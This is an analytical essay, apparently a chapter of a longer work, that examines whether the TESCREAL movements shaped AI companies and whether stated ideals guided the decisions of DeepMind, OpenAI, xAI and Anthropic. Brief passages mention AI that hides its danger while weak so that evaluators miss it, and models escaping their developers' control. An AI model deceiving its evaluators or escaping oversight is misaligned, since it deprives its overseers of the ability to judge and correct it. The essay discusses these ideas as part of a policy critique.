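The gap between Huxley and the AI companies is bigger. Influence doesn't automatically pass down a chain, because each person may take something different from the one before. Max More may have taken the word "transhumanism" from Huxley, and More's mailing list brought Bostrom and Yudkowsky together. But the argument that machines could design better machines came from I. J. Good, who was thinking about computers rather than breeding. The claim that the wish to build AGI descends from eugenics is therefore *resemblance only*.

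Torres also suggests seeing effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics. This is *contradicted* as an account of how effective altruism began. GiveWell opened in 2007, two years before LessWrong, and the Oxford philosophers built on arguments about global poverty that Peter Singer published in 1972.

Gebru and Torres offer evidence that eugenic attitudes survive, too. Bostrom's 2002 list of risks to humanity's future included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought evolution was too slow for this to matter. He had also sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. He apologised for it in 2023, but Torres complains that he didn't withdraw its claim about race and intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, says the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that deducted points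 from people with an IQ below 120.

This is evidence about Bostrom's past and one organisation's methods, but it is weak evidence of descent from eugenics, because many institutions rank people by intelligence. Carl Brigham, a eugenicist, developed the SAT, the American university admissions test. If using such rankings were enough to show descent from eugenics, most American universities would descend from it too.

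### Who counts as a member?

It is *documented* that several of the seven movements shared people and funders, and this is the strongest evidence for the thesis. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel were all Extropians, and each later led or founded another of the movements. Thiel and Tallinn gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in DeepMind.

But Torres defines a TESCREAList in two ways in the same article, as a person who endorses "most or all" of the bundle and as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of the seven movements, including none of them. If "most" means at least four, 64 combinations meet the stricter definition and 120 meet the looser one. Under the looser definition, two people can both be TESCREALists and have no movement in common. One might be an effective altruist who cares about the far future, and the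 other an Extropian who wants to upload his mind and thinks charity is a waste of money.

The links can also be weak. Truthdig counts Altman's $180 million for a life-extension company as transhumanism, but wanting to live longer is little evidence that someone belongs to a movement. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, and Prospect describes him as having embraced the term, but he may have used it only to annoy the people who coined it.

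James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory in a 2023 essay. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). Both want a left-wing futurism of their own, so they aren't simply defending billionaires. The comparison is unfair to the evidence of shared members and funders, which is public and mostly undisputed. It is fairer when the thesis's proponents assume that someone linked to two of the movements holds the beliefs of all seven.

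According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views, and that some don't realise how close their own views are. But they maintain that the ideologies drive the race anyway. That makes the leaders' motives more important than anyone else's, and those motives differ. Altman borrowed arguments from Bostrom, while Hassabis already had his ambition.

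### Do they want the same thing?

According to Torres, the people who fear AI and the people who want to speed it up hope for the same utopia of abundance, immortality and trillions of posthumans living in space. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development because he thinks a badly made AI would destroy that future, while Andreessen wants to reach it sooner.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts much of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread through space. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little, though a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that both parties believe in voting and in the right to criticise rulers.

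Brennan's complaint is that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everybody in it. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. This matters most for longtermism, which Torres considers the most dangerous part of the bundle. Torres cites a calculation by Bostrom that starts from a 1 per cent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² digital lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth

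10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

lives. Anyone who accepts that kind of sum could justify almost any sacrifice now. But as Brennan points out, people who work on AI risk generally think the danger is large and close. If AI might kill everyone within thirty years, concern for people already alive is reason enough to act, and the 10⁵² can be left out.

The longtermist label also gets attached to arguments that don't depend on longtermism. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says that Andreessen's case for speed turns AI development into a longtermist obligation. But the deaths he mentions there, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, would worry even someone who thought only about the near future.

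Torres is right that most of these people expect technology to transform human life, and that outsiders can miss this. But they don't share a single ethics, since they disagree even about whether it matters that minds stay human.

### Would a bad ancestor make the ideas false?

The history of these ideologies isn't enough to discredit work on controlling advanced AI, though *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers argue their influence undermines the work's moral and intellectual legitimacy. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem e/acc's founders borrowed, was a eugenicist. So was Galton, who helped invent the statistical methods that medical researchers use every day. Whether those methods work doesn't depend on either man's views on eugenics.

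*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology* uses the same kind of genealogy against Gebru and Torres. It traces their complaints about utopia and apocalypse to Christian arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century over whether people could bring about God's kingdom on earth. Even if this history is right, the complaints might be justified. An idea's ancestry is a good reason to check it for inherited prejudices, but doing so means examining the arguments themselves.

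### Did they all read the same novels?

The main rival explanation is that these ideas share a common source rather than descending from one another. In 2023 the science fiction writer Charles Stross argued that Silicon Valley's billionaires had grown up on classic American science fiction and were now trying to make it come true. He thinks they have mistaken warnings for plans. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes a joke Stross uses to sum this up, in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale and a company proudly announces that it has built one.

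Boucher and McAvan looked for the author technology leaders mention most and chose Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who died in 2013. His Culture novels describe a society without money or compulsory work, run by superintelligent machines called Minds that are mostly kind to the people they govern. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Hassabis has called the series formative and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Amodei discussed *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" and wrote that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy". Bezos and Zuckerberg have also recommended Banks. Boucher and McAvan's abstract also names Altman, but they support his inclusion only by citing commentators who find OpenAI's vision similar to Banks's.

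It is *documented* that Banks gave Musk and Amodei names and examples. It is *probable*, based on what Hassabis has said, that Banks helped shape how Hassabis imagines life after AGI. The claim that Banks made any of them want to build AGI is *resemblance only*, and Boucher and McAvan don't make it. They regard the novels as a ready-made vision that a powerful person can use to describe or justify a plan. They are particularly interested in Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does bad things for good ends.

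Science fiction in general is harder to use as an explanation. Stross's examples include Asimov, Heinlein, Ayn Rand and Tolkien, while the journalist Sam Freedman thinks the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and 1990s mattered more. Millions of people who never started an AI company read the same books, so a shared taste for Asimov is weak evidence of a common source. It also can't explain why some readers came to fear AI and others became impatient for it. The fiction and the movements also overlap. Vinge wrote novels and the essay that made the singularity famous, and Yudkowsky recruited readers with a 660,000-word Harry Potter story.

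### The Californian explanation

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), a hostile history of these ideas, the science writer Adam Becker links them by both ancestry and atmosphere. The political scientist Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, calls the outlook Becker describes a "loosely shared vision" made from science fiction and analytic philosophy. Its believers trust technology to solve every problem, provided that somebody first makes AI safe. Farrell finds the same hopes for wealth and endless life among the alchemists whom the emperor Rudolf II paid in Renaissance Prague. He also thinks the vision may have helped AI develop, much as Max Weber thought Calvinists' fear of damnation helped start capitalism by driving them to work and save.

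Alchemists wanted to live forever long before transhumanism existed, so groups can share that wish without one having taken it from another. Farrell is less convincing when he writes that all these groups found inspiration in Vinge. Moravec's *Mind Children* and Land's forecast both came before Vinge's 1993 paper, and effective altruism began with donations for mosquito nets. He also says that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI, but that description fits some of its early staff better than it fits Musk, Altman or Brockman.

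Two older histories explain the culture around these ideas without mentioning AGI. In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught in London, argued that the internet industry had combined the hippies' dislike of authority with a free-market faith in property and enterprise, and that the two were held together by a belief that technology determines how society develops. They pointed out that the industry's prophets forgot how much government money had built it, and that the free society they imagined still depended on other people's labour. This description fits the Extropians almost perfectly, but it doesn't fit MIRI, which wants governments to halt AI development.

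Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) gives more detail on how ideas spread. It follows Stewart Brand, who started the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 for people setting up communes, and the WELL, an online forum, in 1985. These brought former commune-dwellers together with engineers and writers, who came to see computers as tools of personal freedom. Kevin Kelly edited publications for Brand and in 1993 became executive editor of *Wired*, which introduced the Extropians to a national readership in 1994. This sequence connects the counterculture to the Extropians' audience, but it isn't evidence that the Extropians got their ideas from Brand.

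Turner's history also suggests how California and Warwick could resemble each other without contact. Brand's circle admired cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Land disputed Wiener's ideas in "Circuitries", and the Warwick unit put "cybernetic" in its name. The shared habit of seeing markets and machines as feedback loops more likely came from Wiener than from any novel.

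### Can the executives' own words settle it?

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to measure what AI's leaders say in public. He listed 19 executives and investors with power over how AI develops, found 32 substantial texts by them published since 2017, and analysed two each by the seven who had written most. He coded sentences for claims such as "technology will bring utopia" and for responses to worries about AI. He then counted the codes per thousand words and gave the most important ones double weight. If *P* is the score for trust in technology and *N* the score against it, then

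adherence = *P* − *N*

balance = min(*P*, *N*) ÷ (*P* + *N*).

A text that scores 10 for and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

The average text leaned moderately towards trust in technology, but the spread was wide. Andreessen's two texts were extreme and one-sided in favour of technology, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily the other way. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of utopia with the idea that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, then either discussed how to manage them or explained them away. Five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic over time, and the most extreme texts on both sides came after ChatGPT's release.

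These results are evidence against a single creed shared by executives. They are weaker evidence of change over time, because the study uses two texts per person and, as Pérez-Urbina warns, differences between them may only reflect different audiences. Musk and Hassabis, two of the most important people in this history, are missing because they had published nothing that met his rules. The study also doesn't show where people got the attitudes it measures.

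In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared what texts from three camps say about the future, society, science, and people's power to change course. The texts were MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded. The three disagreed about almost everything, but Oldenburg and Papyshev found that they all treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy they propose. MIRI proposes a global halt, Andreessen proposes free markets, and DAIR proposes control by the communities that AI affects.

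Shared language does not prove shared descent, because the more useful a way of talking is, the more often people will arrive at it separately. Gebru's institute uses the same kind of language as MIRI and Andreessen, but a simpler explanation than a common origin is that campaigners of all kinds warn that things will go badly unless people listen to them. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) likewise finds that two essays on AGI present it as the next stage in a long historical sequence, but historians have found many such sequences in Marx and in Victorian writing on progress.

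### What would show descent?

Shared rare wording is better evidence of borrowing than a shared tone, and computers can search for it. A researcher could split a large collection of dated texts into overlapping phrases of a few words, discard the common ones, and see who used each remaining phrase first. This would pick up Andreessen's "techno-capital machine". Suppose 20 per cent of people who took an idea from a writer would repeat one of that writer's odd phrases, and 0.1 per cent of other people would use it. Finding the phrase would multiply the odds of borrowing by 200, while finding a common word like "exponential" would hardly change them.

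Citations can show whether a group exists and how far its influence extends. The evidence in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) shows a tight circle among writers on whether machines could deserve moral consideration, with most of the field outside it. Six of the seven references in one early essay by the researcher Brian Tomasik were to people associated with transhumanism or effective altruism. A search for Bostrom's term "mind crime", meaning harm to conscious minds inside a computer, found 33 works that also mentioned him, and at least half appeared to be by effective altruists. But a keyword search of the wider literature found that only 5.6 per cent of items matched "transhumanism" and 2.6 per cent "effective altruism".

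Neither method can show whether people would have built AGI without the bundle. That would require a comparison group with the same skills but no contact with it. Among Chinese founders, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has named AGI as his company's goal and has no known tie to the rationalists, but he started DeepSeek in 2023, when OpenAI had already made the goal famous. Hassabis in London and Schmidhuber in Munich are better examples, because both wanted to build thinking machines before they could have got the ambition from an Extropian or a rationalist. But they are only two people, and neither had yet started a company to build such machines, so the movements may still have mattered for money and timing.

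### One tree, several trees or a climate?

One part of this history fits a single lineage well. The Extropians' mailing list led to Yudkowsky's institute, which led to LessWrong, while Bostrom developed his work on superintelligence alongside them. The members knew one another and left a dated record of their arguments.

Effective altruism and Land's accelerationism have separate origins. Effective altruism joined the first tradition through money and shared houses, while Land's ideas had no known contact with it for years. The remaining similarities, such as the founders' taste for space travel, long life and Iain M. Banks's novels, are best described as part of a shared culture. Andreessen's optimism is also part of that culture, since he was an optimist before he adopted Land's vocabulary.

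Even three separate family trees would be too simple, because the movements later borrowed from one another. E/acc took its name from effective altruism, as a joke, and some of its vocabulary from Land. Torres's comparison in Truthdig fits better than a tree. It likens the movements to towns that have spread until nobody can find the borders. But people in different movements can share ideas and still hold opposing political views, and someone can belong to one movement without having come from any of the others.

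## Do the ideas guide the companies or justify them?

A founder can quote an idea from Bostrom or Land for years and still run a company exactly as someone who had never heard of either would. The technology critic Molly White treats this as the normal case in *Effective obfuscation*, an essay in Citation Needed. White thinks effective altruism and e/acc help the wealthy with "retroactively justifying their choices" but have little effect on important decisions.

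White's main evidence is how well the doctrines suit their followers' financial interests. An effective altruist can justify a very well-paid job at a dubious company by arguing that the donations will do more good than working for a charity. An accelerationist can oppose regulation on the grounds that delay kills people. White asks where to find the former billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and then decided they couldn't justify their fortunes. She concedes that some effective altruists live modestly and give away much of what they earn, but she also points to Sam Bankman-Fried and to the £15 million that prominent members of the movement spent on a manor for conferences.

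Others think that people in AI mean what they say, and that their beliefs explain choices that the profit motive alone would not. Someone who only wanted money would hardly have set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015.

White's argument works better against e/acc than against effective altruism. Effective altruists want rich people to give their money away, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away billions of dollars. E/acc supporters want a technology investor to keep investing and to oppose regulation, which he would probably do anyway. Andreessen may believe every word of his manifesto, but as long as following it requires no sacrifice, his conduct can't show whether he would make one for it.

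### What each view predicts

If a belief guides a company, we would expect the company to sometimes give up money, time or control to follow it. A company that only uses the belief to justify its actions would probably give up very little, and would adjust the belief when its interests change. Most decisions are consistent with both explanations, because building a better model serves both the mission and the shareholders.

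Profitable decisions are weak evidence of whether leaders' beliefs guide them, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that leaders whose beliefs guide them make the profitable choice 90 per cent of the time, and leaders who use their beliefs only as justification make it 95 per cent of the time. Five profitable choices in a row would lower the probability that a leader's beliefs guide them only from 50 to 43 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the first group would make a large sacrifice at some point, and 5 per cent of the second. One such sacrifice would raise the probability from 50 to 86 per cent. Some of the second group would make a sacrifice as an investment, because a reputation for caution helps a company hire researchers and reassure customers.

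The test has another weakness. Many people in AI believe that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it had better be them. That belief gives them a reason to keep their lead if rivals are far behind and to hurry if rivals are close, but almost never a reason to stop, so a sincere believer and a cynic will usually do the same thing.

### DeepMind asks for oversight

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders made it a condition that Google set up an ethics and safety board. Facebook had reportedly offered more money but would not accept such a board. The board met only once, in 2015, at Musk's company SpaceX, a few months before Musk co-founded OpenAI. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal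 reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing.

If the reports are right, turning down a higher offer would be a real sacrifice. The later requests are weaker evidence, since most founders want more independence from a parent company whatever they think about AI. Hassabis's own account also shapes much of what is known about his motives. Mallaby's biography draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

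Hassabis and Legg stayed after Google refused. In 2023 Hassabis took charge of a merged Google DeepMind, which makes the models for Google's products. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post announcing new AI principles for Google that no longer ruled out weapons. Legg had put his fears about AI on record three years before the sale, so concern about AI *probably* shaped what DeepMind's founders asked for, but there is little sign that it limited what they would accept.

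### OpenAI's changing mission

OpenAI has described its mission in its tax filings every year since 2016, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the versions. In the first ones, OpenAI promised to share its plans openly, but that promise was gone by 2020. Every version up to 2023 said that OpenAI would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 version omits that phrase and says only that the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

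Gioino emphasises that the word "safely" has disappeared from OpenAI's mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, takes it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit above safety. But "safely" had only been in the mission since 2022, though earlier versions mentioned safe AI. The new wording is also close to that of the charter OpenAI published in 2018.

The removal of the phrase about financial return is better evidence, though it came long after OpenAI's conduct had changed. In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. The nonprofit kept the phrase in its filings for five more years. If the mission had been guiding the company, the wording should have changed before the structure, or at least at the same time.

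The need for money explains the timing much better. Gioino reports that $6.6 billion of investment raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI restructured. It did so in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft with 27 per cent. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit still controls the company. He values the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion and promises to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on reducing risks from AI. He also says OpenAI made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so at least some of the safeguards came from outside pressure.

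Taylor also points out that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more if the company does well. He means this as reassurance, but the stake gives the nonprofit a financial reason not to slow the company down.

Greg Brockman's private journal is better evidence of his motives than anything he said later in court. In August 2017, while the founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Local News Matters reports that he also thought Musk would be right to say "we weren't honest with him". Brockman testified that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes Musk's lawyer asking why he hadn't donated most of his much larger fortune to the nonprofit. Brockman responded that the nonprofit had done well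 too, with a stake worth as much as $200 billion.

People can want a billion dollars and also want AI to be safe, but the journal makes it hard to argue that the founders considered a for-profit company only because computers were expensive. The mission *probably* served to justify the conversion, because the need for investors and the founders' own interests explain both why it happened and when.

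In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. That promise would be a harder test of whether ideas guide the company. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic and Google, though it could argue that neither meets the conditions.

### Musk's rule and Musk's company

In April 2026, Musk told the jury that nobody seeking to profit from AI should be allowed to build it, because otherwise it might end up "killing us all". Axios reports that he then had to concede that xAI, which he founded, is run for profit.

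The timing is awkward for Musk, who incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023, less than two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause. He was among the letter's best-known signatories. xAI began as a benefit corporation, a legal form that lets a company weigh the public good against profit, but it had given up that status by May 2024. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts its value at about $97 billion.

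Musk could say that since nobody else was going to stop, the world was better off with a competitor who worried about safety. He and Altman made that argument about Google in 2015. But a case for building AI doesn't justify making money from it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified as Musk's expert witness, said the rewards of building AGI first could make safety secondary. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build AGI.

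Musk's earlier conduct passes the test more easily. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, when it was a nonprofit and could pay him no return. By 2017, though, he wanted majority ownership of a for-profit version. The claim that his rule against profit has guided his decisions since then is *contradicted*. His fear of AI may still be sincere. He testified that his brother called the subject "a buzzkill", and he was telling people about it years before he had an AI company to promote.

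### Anthropic's sacrifices and its bill

Anthropic has the best record among the four of acting on its principles when doing so hurt its business, but it has also changed its position under commercial pressure. In the summer of 2022 it had a chatbot ready and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, and the government blacklisted it. But that same month it removed a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy that, whatever its competitors did, it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate.

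Dario Amodei discussed one such conflict in a leaked message to Anthropic staff, which Wired published in July 2025. He told them the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success "is a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He knew the decision conflicted with his principles and disliked that, but he chose the money because he thought Anthropic would otherwise find it hard to stay at the frontier.

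The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, which Politico published on 16 October, is a harder case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws on AI.

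Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill reads like the company's business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and thinks Anthropic's bill might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic replied that the draft contained policies it had been openly recommending since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the bill after some safety advocates said they were "viscerally angry".

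A company that cared only about profit might well write a bill like this, but so might a worried company that wanted something Congress would pass. But the requirement that the risk be imminent is hard to reconcile with the company's own fears. Bostrom feared a machine that behaves well while it is weak. Evaluators who examined such a machine might find no imminent danger, and under this bill the government would then have no power to block it.

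Beliefs about AI risk probably guide some of Anthropic's choices, because it has given up revenue, time and government business. It kept its place at the frontier despite these sacrifices, and whenever that place seemed to be in danger, it set the relevant principle aside.

### What insiders say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote in a public statement that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that sceptics suspect such warnings are meant to make the companies' products look all-powerful.

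Coxon had less reason than most to exaggerate. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns part of OpenAI, but a campaign to slow AI down would hardly help that investment. He was at Anthropic for only four months, so he is a better witness to what his colleagues believed than to how its leaders made decisions.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. That would be an odd thing to tell customers or investors as marketing. He had also worked on the problem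 at Yudkowsky's institute before Anthropic paid him to do so.

Their testimony is good evidence that many staff are sincere. But Coxon complained that sincerity doesn't change what the companies do. He thought researchers saw the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. White could accept nearly all of this, since ideas can justify what a company does even when its staff sincerely believe them, and are more effective when they do.

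### Why do company researchers talk about it more?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the best evidence of what researchers say to one another. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers about AI that can do AI research, the feedback loop that I. J. Good described. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits. Twenty ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

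All seven company researchers said they regularly discussed runaway self-improvement at work and were encouraged to do so. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. Academics described the opposite. One said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another said that academics who don't criticise look as though they don't know enough. A company researcher thought that people in universities feared losing their funding.

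This fits the idea that company leaders influence their staff, but participants offered two other explanations. One was that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies. The other was that people inside the companies are closer to the technology. A former company researcher said they had watched several rounds of objections turn out to be false. Sceptics added that companies answer to investors and have an incentive to promise too much.

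China offers a rough test of whether working closely on the technology is enough to lead people to these ideas, because Chinese companies build powerful models too. If it were enough, their staff should have reached similar conclusions. A Chinese professor in the study said that these companies are "very application oriented" and just want to make money with AI. But this is one person's impression, and DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his goal.

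The study can't measure how much each explanation matters. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than the rest. Ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts made at MATS, the safety training programme. Academics and company researchers may also disagree less than their statements suggest, because worried academics have a reason to keep quiet, and so do sceptics at companies whose leaders are worried. It is *documented* that the subject is respectable inside these companies, at least among the people interviewed. The claim that the companies' culture gave researchers their belief is *resemblance only*, because nobody recorded what they thought before they joined.

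### Did events do the persuading?

Some people changed their minds because they saw how quickly AI improved. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern deep learning, said in 2023 that he no longer thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Douglas Hofstadter, whose book had inspired the teenage Hassabis, had long been sceptical of forecasts about such machines, but said that year that the new systems frightened him. Both pointed to what the machines could do, and neither credited Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

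If leaders of AI companies came to their beliefs in the same way, much of the apparent spread of ideas would be an illusion. The dates of their statements help test this. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, so neither can explain a belief that someone expressed in the 2010s, though earlier advances could.

| Person | Statement before 2020 | Progress that could already have persuaded them |
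|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011: even odds of human-level AI by 2028 | Very little. Deep learning's breakthrough in recognising images came in 2012 |
| Musk | August 2014: AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons | Image recognition, and DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games |
| Altman | February 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity | The same, although he had seen both by February 2014, when he doubted that AGI would work |
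| Amodei | 2016: a paper on accidents in machine learning | The same and more, some of it from his own research |

Legg's forecast is the hardest to explain by events, because he based it on a book and calculations about computing power before deep learning had produced any spectacular results. Altman's case is nearly as useful. AI kept improving during the year he became frightened, but its most famous successes of that decade came in other years, while *Superintelligence* was published in the middle of that one. That makes it more likely that the book and the people around him changed his mind. Amodei's paper doesn't help separate the influence of ideas from that of events, because he was close to both the technology and the people who worried about it.

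Progress in AI is a much stronger explanation for people who joined later. It *probably* did more than any writer to convince staff hired after 2022 that powerful AI was near, because by then they could try the models themselves.

Events explain less about what people think should be done about AI. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both saw ChatGPT's release and drew opposite conclusions. Test scores can show how capable a model is, but not whether its successors will share human goals or whether it would matter if humans were replaced. People had to get their views on those questions from somewhere else.

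The ideas also influenced progress in AI. People who already expected AGI founded DeepMind and OpenAI, and OpenAI spent heavily on larger models when few others would. A programmer who took AI seriously only after using ChatGPT was persuaded by a product that believers in AGI had helped create.
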